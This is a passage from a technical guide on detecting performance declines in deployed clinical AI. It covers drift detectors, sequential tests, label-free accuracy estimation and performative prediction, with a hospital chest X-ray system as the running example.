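The delay also depends on the size of the decline. With the 50-scan design, a rise to 10% takes under four weeks to detect, but a rise to 6% takes about 27 weeks, because the sum still drifts downwards on average at that rate. The frequency of false alarms depends on the baseline. If the true normal rate is 5.5% instead of 5%, which is well within the uncertainty of a 2,000-scan test, false alarms come about once a year instead of once every two years.

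### Estimating the normal rate along the way

Two methods from research on data streams do not require a normal error rate fixed beforehand. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the drift detection method, or DDM. After i cases it calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when

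pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min,

and declares drift when the multiplier reaches 3. The cases between the warning and the alarm then become the training data for a new model.

DDM assumes independent errors and more than about 30 cases. It also assumes that the error rate falls while conditions are stable, because Gama and colleagues designed it for models that keep learning. On a frozen model, DDM detects a decline more slowly because it averages over the whole record. If errors arrive at exactly their average rates, it needs about 1,050 scans to detect a rise to 8% after 2,000 stable scans, and about 1,700 after 10,000. DDM can also give a false alarm early on. There is a 20% chance that the first 31 checked scans contain no errors, in which case the formulas, taken literally, set both minimum values to zero and the next error counts as drift.

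Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which compares recent cases with earlier ones in a window of varying length. It considers ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the older part and reports a change. The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm. ADWIN needs independent results within a known range, but no assumption about the size of the change.

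That generality means small changes take a lot of data to detect. With δ = 0.05, detecting a three-point difference takes about 16,400 scans on each side of the cut, or more than six years of new checks at 50 a week. A version that uses the observed variance needs about 2,600 new scans after 10,000 stable ones, which still takes a year. Users often raise δ. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* raised it to 0.8 because even that value gave no alarms in a drift-free month.

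### Tests that allow constant looking

An ordinary significance test has its stated error rate only if the analyst decides beforehand when to look at the data. A hospital that tests each week's new results at the 5% level has a 99.5% chance of at least one false alarm in two years (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁴).

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that remains valid however often anyone looks. The assessor first uses the test scans to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the error rate before release, and chooses a tolerance ε for increases too small to matter. After each newly checked scan, the method calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the error rate in use. It constructs these bounds so that, with high probability, all of them are correct at once. The alarm sounds if

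Lₜ > U + ε.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance that the method ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen value, such as 5%. The method needs independent cases and a bounded penalty for each error, as with a simple right-or-wrong score. Conditions can drift, but the method then tests the average error rate since monitoring began.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit-reading network images they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with zigzags, and tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Only the shifted digits consistently caused alarms, although people would probably consider that change the most harmless. A method that reported every change in the images would have raised alarms about all three.

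The stronger guarantee delays the alarm. For the X-ray system, U is about 6%. If Lₜ is about three standard errors below the observed rate, which is roughly typical, a system that errs on 8% of scans from the first day will trigger the alarm after about 1,600 checked scans, even with no tolerance. A later decline takes longer to detect because the running average includes the earlier, better results. After two years at 5%, the error rate would have to stay at 8% for another year just for the average to reach 6%.

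Starting a new test at every scan solves the dilution problem. Shin and colleagues do this with e-processes, which track evidence as if it were a gambler's money in a fair game. While the system is healthy, the expected total never exceeds its starting value, no matter when monitoring stops. Their "e-detectors" combine the e-processes begun at successive scans, and CUSUM is a special case. This is why the cautious threshold of 8.56, despite the longer wait, has a guarantee that does not require independent errors. It requires only that the chance of an error on the next scan never exceeds 5%, whatever has happened before.

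### How the detectors compare

To measure detection delay, researchers need to know when a decline began, but this is seldom known in real systems. Most comparisons therefore use data with artificial changes. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each data set and type of change, and tuned each detector on the six data sets it was not being tested on.

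SEED and STEPD, two less well-known detectors, did best overall. ADWIN came close to them when there was a sudden change in which cases appeared, but did worse when the correct answers changed suddenly. CUSUM and DDM ranked lower on most sudden changes. Gradual changes were harder to detect. Tuning helped most of the detectors.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 real and artificial data streams. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised fewer false alarms but took longer to detect changes. In *What Changed?* (2026), however, DDM raised false alarms on stable data at every setting tried.

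One likely reason is that a detector's results depend on the model it monitors. On a single artificial stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one type of model and 1,408 with another. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for the X-ray system, especially because the models in Cerqueira and colleagues' study kept learning and received every label immediately.

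Neither benchmark used the outcomes of a deployed system. Kopanitsa's study of four hospital systems did, but it compared measures of performance instead of detectors. Calibration had clearly declined within three months, before any clear fall in the AUC, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of detector. A hospital can compare detectors by running them on a stable period in its own records and counting the false alarms, then adding artificial errors and timing how long each detector takes to raise an alarm.

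### Which measure to monitor

A rising error rate may reflect only harder cases. The earlier increase in bedside scans, from one in ten to four in ten, would set off a plain CUSUM even though the system reads each kind of scan as well as before.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by giving each scan its own expected error rate pᵢ, and it tests for a rise in the odds of an error by a factor R. Each error adds ln R − ln(1 + (R − 1)pᵢ) to the running total, and each correct reading subtracts ln(1 + (R − 1)pᵢ). A rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% corresponds to an R of 1.65. If the normal error rate is 4% for department scans and 14% for bedside ones, an error adds 0.476 for a department scan and 0.415 for a bedside scan, while a correct reading subtracts 0.026 and 0.087 respectively.

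The hospital should keep both charts. The plain one detects when patients are experiencing more errors, and the adjusted one helps show whether the system has become worse at the same work. The adjustment is reliable only if its inputs capture the relevant differences between patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which used such charts on the outputs of chest X-ray products, adjusted only for age and sex and acknowledges that this may miss other differences.

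Calibration needs its own chart if doctors act on the stated probabilities, because the number of errors can stay the same when calibration changes. Suppose the system gives 200 scans a 30% chance of pneumonia and another 200 a 70% chance, and it reports pneumonia above 50%. If the probabilities are right, it makes about 60 errors in each group. If the true frequencies rise to 40% and 80%, it makes about 80 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so the total is still 120. But about 240 patients now have pneumonia, compared with the predicted 200. The standard deviation of the predicted number is √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9, so a chart of observed minus predicted cases would show the change clearly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can also monitor the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which reflects both calibration and ranking.

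### Subgroups and many charts

A decline in a small group barely affects the overall error rate. If bedside scans are a tenth of the total and their error rate rises from 14% to 24%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 6%, which the 50-scan CUSUM takes about 27 weeks to detect. A separate chart for the five or so bedside scans in each week's sample would take about 12 weeks, or four if radiologists checked 25 bedside scans a week. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) similarly uses CUSUM to track a cancer detector's sensitivity under simulated changes in different groups of patients.

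Each extra chart adds false alarms. If each of 20 charts raised one false alarm every two years, the hospital would have one about every five weeks. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts. Each chart may then raise one false alarm every 40 years, and if each receives 50 checked scans a week, the delay in detecting a rise from 5% to 8% doubles from seven weeks to 14. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulations of monitoring a model's inputs.

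Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that keeping this share low indefinitely requires ever higher thresholds, so a change that happens late can take a very long time to detect. A newer criterion, "error over patience", relates the permitted error to the length of monitoring. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) shows how to meet this criterion by keeping one e-detector for each chart. A single hospital would probably do better to choose a few groups in advance, based on where a decline would do the most harm.

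### Which scans to check

The checked scans have to include some that the system passed as normal, as in a planned long-run study. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of these. It says that reports of harm are not enough on their own, because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

A simple random sample is easy to analyse, but radiologists spend most of their time checking uneventful scans. The hospital can instead sample some groups more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the system passes 900 scans as normal and flags 100, and radiologists check 25 of each. They find one error among the passed scans (4%) and four among the flagged ones (16%). The estimated overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 16% = 5.2%, compared with 10% among the checked scans. In a CUSUM, the risk-adjusted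 weights can also correct for the uneven sampling if the hospital knows the normal error rate in each group.

### Why dangerous misses need something else

At the claimed rate of one dangerous miss in 10,000 scans, a weekly sample of 50 would include one about every four years. If the rate tripled, the first miss would appear in the sample after an average of 67 weeks. By then the system would have made about 20 dangerous misses in the hospital, 13 more than at the old rate. Even if radiologists rechecked every scan, a CUSUM set to allow one false alarm every two years would take about three months to detect the change. In that time, the misses would have affected about four patients.

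The hospital can monitor near misses instead. Since the claim counts a probability below 10% as a miss, a near miss could be a dangerous finding that the system gives a probability between 10% and 50%. The hospital sees about ten dangerous findings a week. If one in ten is normally a near miss and that share doubles, a CUSUM on these findings would detect the increase in about six weeks. This assumes that near misses and real misses increase together, which is plausible if the system becomes generally less sensitive. The assumption would fail if a new fault made the system overlook certain collapsed lungs completely.

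The hospital can also regularly test the system on a fixed set of old scans with known dangerous findings. Because the scans stay the same, worse results can reveal a bad update or a fault in the software that prepares the images. The test can't reveal the effect of a new scanner or different patients until the hospital adds scans from them.

A confirmed dangerous miss should also prompt a review, even if no statistical threshold has been reached. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that grade other clinical AI, recommends reviewing the system after any report of serious harm or the return of a known failure. One miss is weak evidence that the rate has risen, because the claim allows about five a year, but examining the scan may reveal a fault that also affects other patients.

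## Detecting a decline when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the system

A chart of errors cannot show a decline until the outcome labels arrive. Radiologists can usually settle within days whether a scan showed a collapsed lung, but an overlooked tumour may cause no symptoms for two years. With labels that late, a CUSUM that needs seven weeks of labelled cases would raise its alarm more than two years after the decline began, by which time the system would have read another 100,000 scans.

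Some labels never arrive. Suppose ten patients have small tumours and the system flags eight. Doctors send those eight for a CT scan, which confirms the tumours, and send the other two home. If the two later go to a different hospital, the first hospital's records show eight tumours and eight detections. In other cases the label arrives on time, but doctors have acted on the system's warning and prevented the outcome it predicted.

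### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The hospital has the scans and the system's outputs immediately, so it can check whether these have changed. A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between two sets of cases. Images have too many pixels for a direct comparison to work well, so analysts first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of doing this on handwritten digits and small photographs that they had rotated, overlaid with noise or altered in other ways. Overall, they detected the changes best by using the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

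They compared each probability separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value between 0 and 1, the test compares the shares of old and new cases with a probability below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the X-ray system reports on 14 findings and the hospital compares 1,000 old scans with 1,000 new ones. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, a gap of more than about 8 percentage points counts as a change. If 70% of the old scans had a pneumonia probability below 5% and only 60% of the new ones do, the gap is at least 10 points, so the test detects a change.

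Another test, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, compares the whole lists at once. The analyst gives each pair of cases a similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they differ more, and calculates

MMD² = average similarity of old pairs + average similarity of new pairs − 2 × average similarity of mixed pairs.

If pairs within each set have an average similarity of 0.60 and mixed pairs average 0.55, the result is 0.10. The analyst then shuffles the cases between the two sets many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 0.10 or more, the difference is significant at the usual level.

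Rabanser and colleagues applied the first test to the model's outputs. With 100 new images, they detected 47% of their artificial changes, and with 10,000 they detected 79%. With 100 images, they detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones.

### Betting that something has changed

A hospital that runs a two-sample test every week has the problem of repeated looks again. Conformal test martingales avoid it by treating the evidence as a gambler's money, as e-processes do. The input-only version works as follows:

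1. Give each scan a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the most similar old scan.
2. For each new scan, calculate a p-value, the share of scans (counting the new one) with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, this is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
3. Start with one unit of money and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each scan. This is a bet on small p-values, and it is fair if nothing has changed, because the multiplier then averages 1.
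4. Raise the alarm when the money reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 100.

If the new scans became so unusual that their p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the money would grow by about 24% per scan and reach 100 after about 21 scans. Practical versions divide the money between bets on small and large p-values, since nobody knows beforehand which way the p-values will shift.

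When labels are available, the score can be the size of the model's error, and the method then also detects concept shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs the labelled and input-only versions side by side to find the cause of a decline. If only the labelled version raises an alarm, it diagnoses a concept shift. If only the inputs have changed, it gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones and continues monitoring. If the labelled version still raises an alarm after this, the inputs have moved too far from the old data for this adjustment to work.

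In tests on three data sets, the labelled version took an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect a concept shift, compared with 475 to 813 for a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same limit on false alarms. The adjusted method's guarantee assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption, but Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and it holds for the kind of shift they tested. Faster detection doesn't shorten the two-year wait for labels, and until they arrive the hospital can use only the input-only half of the method.

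### Alarms about harmless changes

With enough data, an input test will detect changes too small to matter. If the hospital compares two years with 50,000 scans each, the limit in the first example falls from 8 percentage points to about 1.1. A slightly worse flu season could cause a bigger change than that without the system making any more mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues accidentally found a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though the two sets are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The difference did no apparent harm to the classifier. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their statistical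 tests correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

They also suggest a way to check whether a change in the images is harmful using few labels. The analyst trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, picks the new images it rates most likely to be new, and has an expert label those. For example, a radiologist at the hospital might read the 50 scans in a week that look least like last year's. If the system does well on them, the change is probably harmless. The error rate on these 50 does not estimate the overall rate, because they are the most unusual scans of the week.

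This kind of false alarm can occur even with small samples. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two chest X-ray networks calculate from each image, without changing any output. A monitor of the internal numbers raised the alarm in all six tests, using samples of only 200 images, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers instead altered the images in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, the monitor of the internal numbers detected 97% of the changes and the monitor of the outputs detected 52%.

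Badea and colleagues directly shifted the outputs of two further networks, which made the probabilities less accurate. The output monitor detected all the medium and large shifts, while the internal monitor, otherwise the more sensitive of the two, detected none. The alterations were artificial, and the two main networks fell short of the researchers' own accuracy requirement, so the experiment shows how these monitors can fail but not how often they would in a hospital.

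### Real X-rays during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues tested input monitoring on real scans in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They used a network that reports 14 findings from chest X-rays, and 239,235 X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, using MMD on a combination of image features and model outputs.

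The two kinds of monitoring gave different results when COVID-19 arrived. The network's average AUC stayed about the same through the first wave, while the MMD test raised one alarm for the start of the wave and another for its end, both after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that measured performance is a poor proxy for changes in the data. They are right, but a hospital mostly cares whether a change in the data worsens performance, and here the AUC showed no drop. The AUC was a limited check, though, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. A program had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected the AUC.

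The tests were more sensitive to some changes than to others, and nobody could explain why. With 4,000 images in each set, replacing 5% of the new set with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% with images of patients over 65. Sensitivity also depended on sample size. The test detected the change when 40% of a 4,000-image set was replaced with images of men, but with 500 images it never detected an increase in the share of men. The imaginary hospital needs four weeks to collect 4,000 scans, and a smaller one might need months.

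Input changes did coincide with worse results in another study of chest X-rays. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes. Its AUC fell on every set of new images tested, and the researchers' test for input changes detected sudden shifts in the equipment manufacturer, the patients' ages or the department. An input alarm therefore can't establish whether a model's performance has declined, so a hospital should respond by labelling more scans to find out.

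An input alarm can also show that the labelling plan is out of date. Suppose radiologists check 45 department scans and 5 bedside scans each week, to match the usual mix. If bedside scans then rise to 40% of all scans, the error rate among the checked scans stays at 5%, although the rate across all scans is now 8%. Counting the bedside scans would reveal the change in mix at once.

Evidence from systems in use is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. Another 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and 45 give no formal evaluation.

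### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the error rate itself. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, do this with a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability a model gives to its chosen answer. The assessor takes a set of labelled cases and finds the threshold t at which

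share of labelled cases with confidence below t = error rate on those cases.

The estimated error rate on new cases is then the share of them with confidence below t.

Suppose the X-ray system makes 100 errors on 2,000 labelled scans, and its confidence is below 71% on exactly 100 of the 2,000. If its confidence is below 71% on 8% of next month's scans, the estimated error rate is 8%. The scans below the threshold don't have to be the ones the system got wrong, as long as the share of scans below it rises and falls with the error rate. In tests on standard image and text collections, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

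ATC is poorly suited to detecting dangerous misses. The hospital counts a finding as missed if it is present but the system gives it a probability below 10%, so the system is more than 90% confident that any finding it misses is absent. A new fault that made the system overlook collapsed lungs with high confidence would leave ATC's estimated error rate unchanged or lower it.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. Such predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate cases with large errors from the rest. Using labelled data, the researchers choose a threshold above which a true error counts as large and another above which a predicted error is flagged. They choose the pair that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping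 false flags to at most a fifth of all flags. After release, they track the share of cases flagged.

Suppose the error detector flags 5% of the labelled scans, with 4% being large errors and 1% false flags. If it later flags 9% of new scans, and false flags are still at most 1%, then at least 8% of the new scans must have large errors, twice the 4% it found before. The method raises an alarm when this difference exceeds the statistical uncertainty, using limits that remain valid however often anyone checks the results. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags have not become more common. A new scanner could violate this assumption if its images look odd but are easy to read.

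Amoukou and colleagues tested this on US census data. For each state, they fitted a model to 2014 data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. Any rise in the error rate counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, but a hospital could not rely on the absence of alarms from a monitor that misses about half of the harmful shifts.

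The method may be harder to use on X-rays. Badea and colleagues trained error predictors for two chest X-ray networks, and the predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They also report that newer methods can estimate the numbers of missed and false findings on chest X-rays separately and without labels, but that these methods fail under some controlled shifts.

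### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary model from unlabelled data without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. An estimate is possible only if the old labelled data and the new inputs uniquely determine the new relation between inputs and answers, which they never do without such an assumption.

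The earlier pneumonia example shows why. In it, a shadow appears on 90% of scans with the disease and 5% of the others. Suppose a system flags everyone with the shadow, and one month the share of scans with it rises from 6.7% to 11.8%. This could be a label shift, in which pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on scans as before. It could also be a covariate shift, in which more patients have the shadow but a patient with it is as likely to have pneumonia as before.

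| | Scans with the shadow | Flagged patients who have pneumonia | Error rate | Missed pneumonias per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.7% | 27% | 5.1% | 2 |
| Label shift | 11.8% | 61% | 5.4% | 8 |
| Covariate shift | 11.8% | 27% | 8.8% | 2 |

The scans and the system's outputs are the same in the last two rows. Any monitor that uses only these must therefore give the same result for both, however much unlabelled data it has, even though one row has many more false alarms and the other has four times as many misses.

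An assessor who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the new error rate. For example, if only the share of bedside scans has changed, the hospital can calculate that rate from the known error rates for bedside and department scans. The result will be wrong if the bedside scans have also become harder to read.

In the worst case, outcomes change while the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example, better COVID-19 treatment changed who survived but not how their X-rays looked. An underlying theory might justify assuming that this cannot happen, but for a neural network the only general check is to obtain some labels. Even a small random sample of them limits how wrong the assumption can be.

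### Systems that change their own outcomes

Labels can mislead even when they arrive on time. This is less of a problem for the X-ray system than for one that predicts a patient's outcome, because a collapsed lung is on the scan whatever doctors do next.

Suppose a hospital also has a system that warns when patients are about to deteriorate. It flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of those cases. The measured precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, falls from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed. If another 10 patients deteriorate without a flag, the measured sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients who were flagged, also falls, from 40 of 50 (80%) to 20 of 30 (67%). A CUSUM on either measure would raise an alarm because treatment prompted by the system prevented some of the cases it predicted.

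The same effect can conceal a real decline. Suppose that a year later the model has worsened, and only 30 of the 100 patients it flags would deteriorate without intervention. The staff are also busier and prevent only 10 of those cases. The other 20 patients deteriorate, so the measured precision is still 20%.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a model that makes such predictions as an intervention, like giving a drug. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), Perdomo and colleagues set out the mathematics of performative prediction in 2020 and proposed performative stability. A model is performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them.

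To see how a model might reach such a point, suppose that doctors do more for patients with higher predicted risks, so that a flagged patient's actual risk is 40% minus half the predicted risk. If the model predicts 40%, the actual risk is 20%. Retrained on those results, the model predicts 20%, doctors do less, and the risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the risk goes to 25%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at about 27%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because its predictions match the outcomes, but 27 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate, compared with 20 under the original model. If doctors instead treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 20% indefinitely.

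When a model's predictions influence the outcomes, calibration on those outcomes is a weak test of the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that such a model can pass even a very strict calibration test and still have the highest possible expected prediction error after release.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining is the usual response to a fall in accuracy. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the treatment worked, then changed the recorded outcomes accordingly.

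After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity when its cutoff was set to catch 90% of deaths. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. It fell because the first model's warnings had saved some patients with clear signs of danger. The records show these patients as survivors, so the retrained model learned that the signs are less dangerous than they are. Catching 90% of deaths then required a lower cutoff, which also flagged more of the people who would have survived.

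One model can also spoil the data for another. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, a model of deaths built after a kidney-injury model was introduced lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The wide ranges reflect how little anyone knows beforehand about doctors' compliance or the benefit of treatment. The researchers found that no method of updating the models worked in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients a model's predictions have affected.

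### Harmful predictions that confirm themselves

The helpful models in these examples look worse than they are, but a harmful model can also look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

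Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survived six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long. The model has caused 20 more patients to die within six months, but its AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

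Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on whom the model selects for treatment and on what doctors did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a model with one yes-or-no input, assuming that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises, the model is | If the AUC falls, the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
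| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The hospital's deterioration warnings belong in the first row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so the table isn't a general rule, but it does show that an assessor can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing how treatment changed.

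They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. A hospital that requires stable calibration could therefore withdraw models that save lives while keeping ones that doctors ignore.

### Recovering the outcome without treatment

To tell whether the warning system itself has become worse, the hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the warning. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the general point that when a system affects the outcomes used to assess it, the assessor has to define the target of monitoring causally, and that this definition determines which data are sufficient.

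**Randomly withholding some alerts** is the most reliable way to detect a decline. Suppose the system raises 1,000 alerts a year and the hospital hides a random 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 patients deteriorate, compared with 180 of the other 900 (20%), the precision without treatment is still about 40% and the alerts halve the risk. This assumes that staff do not notice the danger unaided, because otherwise they will treat some of the 100 anyway. The 95% interval for the precision is about 30% to 50%, so a real fall from 40% to 30% could go unnoticed for a year.

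It also does serious harm, because about 20 of the 100 patients deteriorate who would not have done so with an alert. A hospital can defend this while nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in a drug trial, and an ethics committee should approve it. Once the benefit is clear, it is very hard to justify withholding alerts from patients in danger just to check the model. Hiding alerts only for patients just above the cutoff would do less harm, but it would provide no information about those at highest risk.

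An easier way to estimate the effect of alerts, without hiding any, is to compare patients just above and just below the alert cutoff. If the system raises an alert at a predicted risk of 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only the second group gets alerts, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alerts. This method is called regression discontinuity, and *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends it to models and cutoffs that change over time. The method measures the effect of being assigned an alert, whether or not treatment follows, and it fails if staff can adjust the inputs to push a patient over the cutoff.

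**Recorded treatments** let the hospital learn from flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat. These patients are not typical of everyone flagged, so the analysis has to adjust for the doctors' reasons. Suppose that of 100 flagged patients, 50 look ill and have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment, while 50 look well and have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Of the 50 untreated patients, 14 deteriorate, or 28%, although 40% of all flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment. The analyst can correct this error only if the records show who looked ill, by calculating the rate among untreated patients in each group (6 of 10 and 8 of 40) and averaging the two rates to get 40%.

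This approach puts no patient at extra risk, but it needs better records than most hospitals keep. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that the data may not show whether anyone used the model for a given patient. Even if they do, the doctor may have modified the recommendation, or the ward may not have carried out the decision. The hospital should therefore log separately whether the model was used, what the doctor decided and what the ward did. The method also fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because that leaves nobody to compare them with.

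**Reconstructed outcomes** are estimates of what would have happened without the intervention, used in place of the observed outcomes. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes this method for patients who start taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Analysts estimate how long each patient would have survived without the drug, then score the model in the usual way. In the warning example, if trials show that treatment halves the risk, 20 observed deteriorations among 100 treated patients imply that 40 would have deteriorated without treatment.

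The result depends on the assumed benefit of treatment. If the treatment prevents only a third of cases on this hospital's wards, the same 20 deteriorations would have been 30 without it, and the model's precision really has fallen, to 30%. An assessor should repeat the calculation across the plausible range of benefits and treat a decline as established only if it appears at every value in that range.

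The hospital would do best to randomise the warning system's alerts during the first months of use, while their benefit is still uncertain, and to log alerts, decisions and treatments from the first day. After those months, it can rely on the logs and the comparison at the cutoff. It should also count deteriorations among all its patients, flagged or not, because a model can harm patients and still pass every check of its predictions.

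## Assessing and monitoring language models and agents

A later diagnosis can show whether the X-ray system was right about a scan. Suppose the hospital also uses a language model, a network that is trained on text and answers requests in ordinary words, to draft discharge summaries. It then adds an agent, a language model that can operate other software, to book follow-up scans. Assessing both still depends on counting failures over a known amount of use, but this is harder than it was for the X-ray system.

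Doctors can ask a language model for almost anything, so nobody can list its possible inputs or say how often each will occur. People also change what they ask for as they get used to a model. A summary has no single correct version to score a draft against, and it can fail in several ways. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) assesses accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because a true answer can still be dangerous, or too complicated for a patient to act on. The same request can also produce different answers, since the software usually chooses each word partly at random.

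An agent takes many actions in sequence, so a mistake at one step becomes the input to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that test results stay valid until someone updates the system, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may behave differently next month without any update. Finally, the model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it without the hospital doing anything.

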